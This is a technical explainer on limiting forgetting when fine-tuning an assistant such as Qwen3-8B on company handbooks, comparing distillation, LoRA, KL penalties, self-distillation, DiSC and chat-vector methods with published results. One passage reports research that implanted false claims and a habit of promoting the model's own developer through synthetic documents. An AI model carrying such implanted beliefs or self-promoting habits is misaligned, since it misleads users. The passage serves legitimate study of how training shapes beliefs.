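The medical model may have recovered poorly partly because its answers were long, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this. The model reasons at length before it answers, and they allowed up to about 32,000 tokens per reply. Li and colleagues found that a teacher becomes less useful as an answer grows. They cut off a student's mathematical reasoning at different points and had the teacher finish it. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only two points, because the teacher was continuing a text quite unlike anything it would have written.

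Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable later on. In the 15,000-token runs, the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning.

This matters for instruction following because a requested format usually applies to the final answer, which comes after the reasoning. The company could run part of the repair with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode off, so that the formatted reply comes first. The Kuaishou team randomly chose the mode for each prompt, and instruction following recovered substantially in both modes.

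### When the teacher erases new skills

Distillation moves the student towards the teacher's behavior even where the student has become better. Li and colleagues took a small model that reinforcement learning had made much stronger at mathematics and distilled it on mathematics problems, using its earlier checkpoint as the teacher. The model lost everything it had gained. Distilling from a larger model in the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, reduced the student to the same level. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of what the student will learn from it.

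The original Qwen3-8B has never seen the company's handbooks. Suppose a repair prompt asks how much notice a contractor must give, and the student correctly answers "sixty" days with a probability of 0.90. If the original model gives that word a probability of 0.05, its reward is

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx -2.9,$$

a much heavier penalty than the −0.80 for opening with "The" instead of a bullet. Enough prompts like this would train the handbook out of the model again. The company should keep such questions out of the repair set, or use the specialized model as a second teacher for them.

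A more selective approach is to distill only where the teacher does better. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) developed this in *Agentic-OPD* for agents, models that work through a task with tools such as a search engine. The researchers noticed that a model can forget how to solve some tasks during a single reinforcement-learning run. In one run, the final checkpoint solved 2,808 validation tasks, although 4,553 had each been solved by at least three saved checkpoints. The researchers used the older checkpoints as teachers for the best one. The method distills only on problems that the teacher solves more often than the student, and uses only the student's failed attempts at them. Average accuracy on search questions rose by 2.6 to 7.4 points in three models.

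The method needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as following format instructions. The company could run both models on prompts with word limits or bullet counts, then distill from the original only where it complies more often. That might avoid some of the side effects that Raj and colleagues saw. It wouldn't help with tone, because no such checker exists for it.

### What the prompts never touch

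The distillation loss is an average over the prompts in $D$ and the student's answers to them. If no prompt asks for JSON, the loss doesn't measure how well the student writes it. Training can then improve the student's JSON only indirectly, by changing weights that JSON shares with the behavior the prompts exercise. Mathematics questions repaired translation in the Indic model this way, but such transfer isn't guaranteed.

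Knowledge seems to benefit less from this indirect effect than habits do. A habit affects thousands of different answers, far more than the few that mention a given fact about Peruvian history. Distillation restored little general knowledge in the shopping model. With thinking on, Kuaishou's model regained only 1.5 of the 19.3 points it had lost on MMLU-Pro, and the team suspects that its general questions weren't diverse enough. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because with thinking off the same model regained more than half of its loss and ended with a higher score than with thinking on.

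The choice of prompts therefore matters more than their number. Li and colleagues got better results with prompts from the teacher's own post-training data than with other mathematics problems. The student's outputs became less varied, however, so they recommend mixing in other prompts. Just putting the same problems in the teacher's usual format also helped. The company doesn't have Alibaba's prompts, but it can sample likely substitutes from the original Qwen3-8B and add requests from its own logs.

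Such a set will still miss some behavior, because neither the staff nor the model often writes the requests that elicit it. For example, the original Qwen3-8B might refuse every request to forge a contract, but if the set contains no such request, the repair never compares that refusal with the damaged model's response.

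## Learning new material with less damage

None of the repairs tested restored everything, but the company can also reduce the damage in the first place by changing how its model learns the handbooks. The least demanding changes keep ordinary fine-tuning but limit how far it alters the model. Newer methods replace the fine-tuning loss with one that trains a copy of the model, which hasn't seen the new material, to match the outputs of the model when it is shown that material. None of these methods needs Alibaba's data.

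### Lower learning rates and LoRA

The simplest restraint is a lower learning rate. LoRA instead limits the form of the update, by training two thin matrices beside each frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\,BA,$$

where $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $a$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $r = 16$ leaves 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

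Padmanabhan and colleagues tried both restraints when they trained four models on synthetic news. They ran every method at the learning rate that taught ordinary fine-tuning the most news. They then tried ten rates for ordinary fine-tuning and kept the run that learned the most while losing no more than about five points on IFEval, mathematics and code. Each cell gives the IFEval score, then the score on questions about the news:

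| Model | Original | Fastest-learning rate | Gentler rate | LoRA | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7 / 15.5 | 65.8 / 40.9 | 76.7 / 36.3 | 75.9 / 35.6 | 69.8 / 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3 / 20.1 | 68.1 / 35.1 | 82.0 / 33.9 | 80.8 / 31.0 | 64.9 / 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 72.7 / 26.4 | 64.4 / 44.6 | 69.7 / 38.5 | 68.5 / 45.0 | 70.0 / 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 / 16.3 | 75.5 / 35.4 | 83.7 / 32.6 | 88.0 / 29.9 | 77.8 / 30.8 |

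With the lower learning rate, Llama kept 14 more points of instruction following and scored about one point lower on the news questions, a difference within the sampling error of a 500-question test. Qwen3-8B kept eight more points on IFEval and scored three points lower on the news. A company that picks whatever rate gives the best score on its own questions will therefore probably do avoidable damage. The results for the lower rate are slightly inflated because the researchers chose it using the same benchmarks they report. Choosing the rate this way also can't protect tone or refusals, which those benchmarks don't measure.

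LoRA reduced forgetting in all four models, but three of them learned less. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, full fine-tuning at the lower learning rate led to more learning and less forgetting than LoRA did. The comparison slightly disadvantages LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning but was run at the same one here. However, Marek et al. and Thinking Machines also found that models trained with LoRA learned less and still forgot, so using LoRA does not replace testing several learning rates.

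### A KL penalty on the new text

In the last column, training also penalized the model for moving away from the original model's predictions. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe no replay text, so they presumably compared the two models on the news passages themselves. Marek and colleagues' KL replay loss, which prevented forgetting in their experiments, compared the models on other text.

Suppose the penalty is a forward KL with weight $\lambda$. Adding it to the next-token loss is the same as training towards a blend of two targets:

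$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,P(v) \;+\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbf{1}[v = y],$$

where $P$ is the original model's distribution and $y$ is the token in the document. Say the handbook gives a notice period of "sixty" days and the original model gave that word a probability of 5%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the value in these tests, the target for "sixty" is 91%. At $\lambda = 1$ it is 52%. A stronger penalty resists the very predictions the company wants to change. Meanwhile, no handbook passage contains an employee's request for three bullets, so the penalty never compares the models on one.

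The results fit this reasoning. The penalty changed IFEval scores by between −3 and +6 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and news scores fell in every model. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) also tried the penalty while teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct recent news. A weight of 0.1 made little difference to what the model learned, but weights of 0.3 or more made it learn much less.

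Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, found the same problem in software agents. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 records of an agent fixing bugs. Adding a KL penalty on those records lowered the model's average divergence from the original to 0.043, compared with 0.073 without the penalty, but did not improve its overall results on three unrelated benchmarks. Another method, which limits the size of each update, kept the model very close to the original, but the model fixed one bug fewer than before training.

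Their own method varies the pull from one step of the agent's work to the next. Before training, the frozen original model scores each recorded step twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the action the agent took. If $b_t$ and $s_t$ are the probabilities of token $t$ without and with the hint, the weight on imitating that step is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_t \max(s_t - b_t,\, 0)}{\sum_t (1 - b_t)}.$$

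A step gets a high weight if its wording follows from the action and a low one if it is full of one agent's verbal habits. Where the weight is low, the target stays near the original model's predictions. The resulting model solved 59 of 89 target tasks, as many as ordinary fine-tuning, and almost matched the original elsewhere. A model trained with the average weight, 0.35, applied to every step solved only 50, fewer than the original's 54. These are single small tests, and none measures ordinary instruction following, but they suggest that where training departs from the original model matters as well as how far.

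### Why on-policy training forgets less

Reinforcement learning tends to damage earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Two papers from 2025, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, link this to on-policy training, which means training on the model's own attempts. Many versions of a model could solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to produce one close to the original because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives.

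Suppose the original model's replies to a question about notice periods fall into four groups, with invented probabilities:

| Reply | Original | Trained to imitate a correct paragraph | Closest model that is always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in bullets | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Correct, in a paragraph | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, in bullets | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, in a paragraph | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
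| Reverse KL from the original | 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Both trained models always answer correctly. The one trained by imitation has also stopped using bullets, because its example answer happened to be a paragraph. The other was trained with a grader that checks only correctness, so its training did not push it to drop bullets.

*RL's Razor* went further and proposed that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared six training methods and did not find this pattern consistently. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the data instead of the method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 23 datasets cut to the same size and tested it on five benchmarks outside mathematics. The further the model had moved, the more it had forgotten, with an absolute rank correlation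 of 0.85.

They then kept the mathematics problems the same and changed only the solutions. Long reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 did the most harm, R1's short final solutions did less, and the model's own correct solutions preserved its coding ability while improving its mathematics. So divergence seems to be a useful warning for a company choosing between training sets, but the agent experiment shows that reducing it with a penalty doesn't bring the same benefit.

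Reinforcement learning is little help for learning from handbooks, because a document doesn't come with a way to grade the model's outputs. The methods below try to get some of the same benefit from examples or raw text.

### Rewriting the material in the model's own words

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposed having the original model restate each example answer, then training on the restated answers. The content stays the same, but the wording is closer to what the model would have written, so training should need to change the model less.

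Padmanabhan and colleagues adapted this to documents by having each model rephrase its training passages. This failed to protect instruction following. All four models scored lower on IFEval than with ordinary fine-tuning, on both the news and the biomedical texts. The worst case was Qwen3-8B, which fell to 49.9%.

The kind of text being rewritten may explain the difference. A reworded answer is still an assistant's reply to a user, while a reworded news passage contains the same surprising facts and doesn't respond to anyone. If the company has questions and answers about its handbooks, rewriting those answers is more promising than rewriting the handbooks.

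### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the example answer as a hint for a teacher instead of a text to imitate. A capable language model shown a worked example can usually follow it without any training. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), one model therefore plays both parts:

1. The student sees only the question $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
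2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the question and the demonstration $c$. Its prompt asks for a response of its own.
3. The teacher computes its probabilities for each token position in the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student towards those probabilities.

The loss is the reverse KL between the two:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, c)}\right].$$

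This loss has the same form as the on-policy distillation loss used for repair, except that the teacher now has information the student doesn't. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the forward KL at each position, still computed on the student's own answers.

The advantage over imitation shows up at individual tokens. Suppose the demonstration opens with "The" and gives the notice period as "sixty" days. With invented teacher probabilities, a training step at these positions would move the raw scores in proportion to the last two columns:

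| Token | Student | Teacher, shown the demonstration | Push from imitation | Push from self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-" (opens a bullet) | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.47 | +0.60 | +0.07 |
| "sixty" (later in the reply) | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.90 |

Training moves the model almost as strongly toward the new fact, but only about a tenth as strongly toward the format. This depends on the teacher taking the content from the demonstration and otherwise answering as usual.

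Shenfeld and colleagues tested that assumption on tool use, where the model must turn a request into a correctly formed call to a program. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% when shown the matching demonstration. The demonstration contained the correct call, so the perfect score alone means little, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 responses they read. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68 nats (units based on natural logarithms), against 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The 0.68 figure is for the teacher itself, before any student has learned from it.

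They then trained the model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions separately. Its IFEval score started at 74.3%:

| New task | New-task score, ordinary / SDFT | IFEval, ordinary | IFEval, ordinary then repaired | IFEval, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 66.2 / 70.2 | 35.3 | 52.9 | 66.8 |
| Tool use | 63.2 / 70.6 | 49.8 | 59.1 | 71.9 |
| Medicine | 35.5 / 40.2 | 56.6 | 67.6 | 72.3 |

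The "ordinary then repaired" column shows the results of Thinking Machines' method of distilling from the original model afterwards. In these tests, preventing the damage worked better than repairing it. Still, the chemistry run lost 7.5 points on instruction following, a drop that is easy to miss in the average over six benchmarks, which fell by only one point.

For new facts, the team used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. Next-token training on the raw articles produced fully correct answers to only 9% of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs reached 80%, and SDFT reached 89%. Showing the teacher the article without a worked answer lowered SDFT's score to 75%, so the company would need to write or generate questions about its handbooks. The team tested forgetting only on the skill tasks, so the results don't show how well instruction following survived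 learning new facts.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student must generate answers during training. The student may also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for the teacher. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly prevents this.

### A theory of sparse updates

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why self-distillation forgets less. It treats reasoning as a walk through a graph of statements. Statements that differ only in wording form a cluster, and only moves between clusters count as real steps of the argument. The teacher gets a hint that lists only these steps.

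The distillation loss makes no correction at points in the walk where teacher and student agree. Uemura and Suzuki prove that training with such hints changes only the transitions out of the hinted statements. Imitating a full solution changes the transitions at every statement along the path, including trivial statements where several continuations were equally good. Both methods can learn a single task, but over a sequence of tasks, imitation can overwrite what the transitions at trivial statements contributed to earlier tasks.

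The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the original model already handles the trivial moves well and that related tasks agree on every real step. Tasks can then conflict only over trivial moves, which self-distillation leaves unchanged by construction. Preserving the model's habits also preserves some of its initial errors. SDFT also differs from this setup because its teacher is given a whole demonstration rather than a short list of essential steps.

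### The October 2026 retest

Zhu and colleagues ran SDFT on other models and got much worse results. They used the published code with a correction to the direction of the KL, and gave every method the same learning rate and number of passes. They also tested their own alternative, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). Each cell shows the new-task score, then IFEval:

| Model and new task | Original | Ordinary | SDFT | GCD |
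|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tool use | 34.0 / 53.3 | 60.8 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 41.2 | 66.3 / 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tool use | 52.6 / 54.0 | 66.0 / 46.1 | 35.1 / 53.6 | 67.0 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, recent news | 1.5 / 53.3 | 36.8 / 43.4 | 10.3 / 35.1 | 38.0 / 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recent news | 0.3 / 54.0 | 48.3 / 47.8 | 5.8 / 50.1 | 45.8 / 50.6 |

SDFT made Llama worse at the task it was learning, reducing its correct calls from 51 to 34 out of 97. Five runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result. Llama kept its instruction following, but that doesn't make up for failing to learn the task. With SDFT, the small Qwen model lost 12 points on IFEval, almost as many as with ordinary fine-tuning.

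Zhu and colleagues blame the student's own answers. When the student knows nothing about an event, it writes a wrong answer, and the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in that answer are a poor training signal. This explanation fits the news results but fits Llama's tool-use results less well, because Llama could already solve half of those examples.

The two studies also differ in ways that could matter. Shenfeld and colleagues tuned the settings for each method, while Zhu and colleagues checked other learning rates for SDFT only in the news experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues had already reported that SDFT does worse than ordinary fine-tuning at three billion parameters. In the disaster experiment, the teacher received a whole article as well as the answer, and the training set was about five times as long as the articles. The news experiment had 400 short question-and-answer pairs.

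Llama starts at 54.0% on IFEval in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but at 85.3% in Padmanabhan and colleagues' tests, which used each model's chat template. Zhu and colleagues kept the testing software's default settings, which probably left the template out, so their scores may be a weaker guide to how an assistant behaves in ordinary chat.

GCD keeps the informed teacher but drops the student's own answers. Both models read the demonstration $y^*$ token by token, and only the teacher has already seen all of it:

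$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big).$$

The teacher can usually predict the next word by copying, but it leaves some probability on alternatives, such as "mass" where the demonstration has "weight". At positions where the teacher's prediction was uncertain, ordinary fine-tuning raised the demonstrated token's probability to 94% on average, and GCD raised it to 86%. Spreading a little probability evenly over all tokens didn't help nearly as much, so it matters which alternatives receive the probability.

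GCD learned about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better, without having to generate answers, but it did little to prevent forgetting. Averaged over five general benchmarks, it retained less than SDFT in six of the seven comparisons, though often because SDFT had learned so little. After training on tool use, GCD's IFEval scores were within two points of ordinary fine-tuning in both instruction-tuned models.

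### Small models and larger relatives

Koh and colleagues also found that SDFT fails in small models. When small Qwen2.5 models acted as teachers and rewrote tool-use demonstrations, accuracy fell to about 60%, and 8% of the rewrites lost their reasoning.

Their remedy, synthetic self-distillation, gives a somewhat larger model of the same family the question and the demonstration and has it write an answer in its own words. The method discards answers that no longer match the demonstration's result, then trains the small model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss.

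They tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on four sets of new material. Their method raised the average new-task score from 34.2% to 56.4%, compared with 52.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 44.1% for SDFT. The average on 14 tests of older abilities fell from 42.8% to 41.7%, compared with 40.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those averages include instruction following but don't show it separately.

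On tool use, students learned more from Qwen2.5-14B's rewrites than from Gemma-4-31B's, even though only 82% of Qwen's were correct, compared with 99% of Gemma's. The Qwen rewrites were closer to the students' own wording. For Qwen3-8B, the equivalent would be to have Qwen3-14B rewrite answers about the handbooks, but that might not be worthwhile, because an eight-billion-parameter model may be able to rewrite them well enough itself.

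### Models that think before answering

Qwen3-8B's thinking mode complicates self-distillation because example answers seldom include the long reasoning that thinking models write. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5% and its responses became much shorter. SDFT instead raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the responses' length.

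In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models with a teacher that saw full solutions, then tested them on three mathematics competitions. All five got worse, with Qwen3-8B's average falling from 63.5% to 57.8%.

A teacher model that already has the solution gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model uses when it reconsiders, so the student learns to write fewer of them. This hurt performance mainly when the models were allowed very long answers. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better.

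Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing the whole solution, which is consistent with Uemura and Suzuki's argument for sparse hints. Turning thinking off during training also helped. Qwen3-4B then averaged 59.0%, compared with 59.1% originally, even though the tests ran with thinking on. The company could also turn thinking off during training, since questions about notice periods rarely need long reasoning.

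### Learning directly from documents

SDFT and GCD both need example answers, but most of what the company has is plain text. Padmanabhan and colleagues designed Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC) for that case. It picks up to five sentences from a document. For each one, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything before the sentence, while the student sees the sentence alone. Training minimizes the difference between their predictions:

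$$L = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) \,\|\, p_\theta(s_i)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence and $I$ is the set of chosen ones.

Suppose a handbook explains the terms for contractors at a site called Northgate, and a later sentence reads "Northgate contractors must give sixty days' notice." With the earlier part in context, the teacher might give "sixty" a probability of 0.90, while the student gives it 0.05 without that context. That token contributes $0.90 \ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.6$ to the loss, before the small terms for other words. The earlier text has little effect on the predictions for "must" and "give", so the teacher and student nearly agree and training barely changes those predictions, whereas the next-token loss would raise the probability of every word in the sentence.

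However, the student needs some clue about the subject. If the sentence were "They must give sixty days", the student might learn to predict sixty days for everyone.

No model has to generate text, and one pass through each model covers all the chosen sentences. This table compares DiSC with ordinary fine-tuning on the synthetic news, with both at learning rates chosen to limit forgetting. Each cell gives IFEval, then the news score:

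| Model | Ordinary, gentler rate | DiSC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.7 / 36.3 | 77.7 / 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.0 / 33.9 | 79.1 / 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 69.7 / 38.5 | 70.0 / 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7 / 32.6 | 83.2 / 37.4 |

Models trained with DiSC learned more for about the same damage. DiSC didn't protect instruction following better than a carefully chosen learning rate did, and Llama and Qwen2.5-7B lost about five points more in code with DiSC. On the biomedical documents, all four models again learned the most with DiSC, though two of them by only one point.

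Even with DiSC, Qwen3-8B answered 37% of the multiple-choice news questions correctly, which is modest for a company that wants reliable answers about contracts. Its original score of 16% was below chance because the wrong options included outdated facts it had learned. DiSC also does not use general chat prompts. The company could add a KL replay loss on such prompts to the same training run, but Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test this combination.

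## Going back to the base model

The methods so far all start from the released assistant. Alibaba also published the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the company can train that version on the handbooks instead. It can then add the effect of Alibaba's post-training by arithmetic on the weights, or post-train the updated base model with another developer's published recipe.

### Adding the difference back

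Post-training changed each weight of the base model by some amount, and the full list of changes is the chat vector. To reuse it, the company adds it to the base model it has trained on the handbooks:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{updated base}} + (\theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

For an invented model with two weights, the sum looks like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
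|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Original assistant | 0.53 | −0.21 |
| Chat vector | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Base model after the handbooks | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| New assistant | 0.51 | −0.16 |

The handbooks changed the base model by −0.02 and +0.05. Adding those changes to the original assistant also gives 0.51 and −0.16. Adding the chat vector to the updated base model therefore gives the same result as adding the handbook update to the assistant, unless one scales either first.

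Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used this arithmetic to build assistants in other languages. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and added the difference between Meta's chat model and its base. GPT-4 rated the answers to 80 general questions, and another OpenAI model judged the safety of answers to 200 prompts about insults:

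| Model | Rating out of 10 | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Updated base, fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples | 6.13 | 66.0% |
| Chat model given the same Chinese training and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% |
| Updated base plus chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% |
| Updated base, fine-tuned, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% |

The chat vector did better than the 80,000 examples without using any Chinese instructions, and combining the two did best.

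Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, call the same difference an instruction residual. They trained both versions of Llama 3 8B on recent news articles, then added the residual to the base version. Each cell gives the strict prompt-level IFEval score, then the average over nine benchmarks:

| News tokens | Assistant trained directly | Base trained, residual added |
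|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 62.9 | – |
| 100 million | 29.2 / 60.3 | 37.5 / 63.1 |
| 500 million | 26.8 / 59.4 | 36.8 / 63.3 |
| 1 billion | 22.6 / 58.0 | 37.5 / 63.1 |

The advantage is four points at 500 million tokens and five at a billion. About four of those five points come from IFEval, which the average counts four times, once for each version of the score. The advantage is therefore good evidence for instruction following in particular, but the study didn't test whether either model had learned the news. On grade-school arithmetic, the model with the residual got nearly as many answers right as the original, but its score under strict matching of the answer's format fell from 75% to about 50%.

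### Training the base model for the assistant's benefit

*Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ordinary fine-tuning by training base models on 2,000 instruction examples and adding the updates to the matching assistants. Averaged over 19 benchmarks of mathematics, code and reasoning, which did not include IFEval, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% originally, 69.2% after direct fine-tuning and 71.5% with the transferred update. For Llama-3.1-8B, the transferred update was only 0.2 points better than direct fine-tuning. New skills also transferred. On questions about charts, Gemma 3 27B rose from 41.9% to 60.3% with direct training and to 63.8% with the transferred update.

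Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) study a case closer to the company's handbooks in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. To learn how beliefs affect a model's behavior, they used synthetic documents to teach Qwen3-14B five false claims. False claims are convenient because the model can't have known them already. They trained some LoRA adapters directly on the assistant. They trained others on the base model and then added them to the assistant, which they call grafting.

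| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the new claims | General ability | Firmness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Trained directly | 92.8 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Trained directly, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

General ability is the average score on IFEval, two knowledge tests and tool use. The last column measures how clearly the model prefers one item to another across 500 items, and this measure tends to drop when fine-tuning damages a model. The third row matters most because it compares the methods at about the same amount of learning. There, direct training lowered general ability by more than 12 points, while grafting lowered it by less than one.

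Results were weaker in other settings. When the documents described a habit, such as promoting the model's own developer, instead of a fact, grafted versions of Llama-3.3-70B showed the habit much less than directly trained ones (42.5 out of 100, against 74.6), and both methods lowered general ability by about six points. Grafting also only approximates training the base model and then repeating post-training. Nutter and colleagues ran that full sequence once, with Qwen3-14B and a small post-training set. The resulting model scored 92% on grade-school arithmetic, compared with 65% for the grafted model and 3% for the directly trained one.

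### Why addition works

Two changes to a network add up cleanly if neither alters the effect of the other. Take a network whose output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. If post-training raises one weight by 2% and the handbooks raise the other by 2%, the output becomes

$$1.02 \times 1.02 = 1 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.0004.$$

The last term, the interaction, is negligible. If both changes were 50%, it would be 25%, half as large as either effect, and the combined network could behave in ways that neither training run produced.

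Post-training changes the weights very little. Wu and colleagues divide the total absolute difference between the base and post-trained weights by the sum of both models' absolute weights. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.016, so the average change is about 3% of the average weight. But these small changes are enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant, so an update of similar size could presumably undo them, though its direction must matter too.

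Training the base model probably gives a better direction than training the assistant directly. A handbook page is unlikely text for an assistant, partly because its facts are new and partly because it isn't a reply to anyone. Training the assistant on the page therefore teaches the facts but also weakens the habit of replying. The base model already writes documents, so training has less to change besides the facts. In a related result, Wu and colleagues found that the first-step gradient on their instruction examples was 3.25 times as large in the assistant version of Qwen3-8B as in its base model.

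Nutter and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3, whose developer published a checkpoint from every training stage. They trained one adapter on the checkpoint from before post-training and three more on the checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and on the final assistant. They then added each adapter to the final assistant. The three later adapters lowered its firmness of preferences from 61.3 to between 31.9 and 44.2, but with the first adapter it was 63.4. The first adapter also produced a weaker form of the trained habit, which scored 42.4, compared with 57.0 for direct training.

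### How far apart the models can be

The chat vector can come from a different version of the model that receives it. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added the chat vector of Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the IFEval score from 36.4% to 83.3%, higher than the 80.5% of Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant.

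A vector can also transfer a single skill. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, subtracted the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a version that other researchers had trained to reason, and added the difference to a Japanese model of the same architecture. The Japanese model then solved 10 of 30 competition problems in Japanese, up from 4. This result comes from a single run, and the grading counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Long reasoning contains many numbers, so the true gain may be smaller.

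To find where addition fails, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's pretraining. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, computed the differences, and added them to the other checkpoints. These are the final checkpoint's scores on grade-school word problems:

| Difference added to the final checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| From 300,000 steps into the main stage | 19.6 |
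| From 600,000 steps | 17.3 |
| From the end of the main stage, at 929,000 steps | 70.3 |
| From midway through the short last stage | 77.1 |
| Its own, from direct fine-tuning | 75.5 |

At roughly four million tokens per step, the difference from the end of the main stage was about 50 billion tokens out of date, and adding it gave half the benefit of direct fine-tuning. The differences from 300,000 and 600,000 steps were more than a trillion tokens out of date and did severe harm. Lin and colleagues conclude that addition works between two models when performance stays high along the straight line between them in weight space. The company could check this by testing a model halfway between its base model and the updated one.

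Ten million tokens of handbooks is far less than these amounts of training, but the learning rate also affects how far a model moves. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on only about 97 million tokens of Portuguese oil-drilling reports, at a fairly high learning rate. Adding the adapters to the assistants at full strength did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's answers to questions about drilling, and it made Llama-3.1-8B's worse.

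The models need the same architecture, because weights of different shapes can't be added. Changing the vocabulary alters the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Huang, Li and colleagues had this problem with a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B, so they left those layers out and added the rest of the vector at half strength. The result scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the model's official assistant. Matching shapes aren't enough if the models were pretrained separately, because two networks can store the same feature in different places, and then the vector changes the wrong weights.

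Jindal and colleagues swapped residuals between Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters and saw almost no gain. They attribute this to the models' small size, but the two generations may also differ too much for the residuals to transfer well.

### Choosing the strength

Anyone combining weights can scale the update before adding it. Averaging a trained model with the original is the same operation:

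$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

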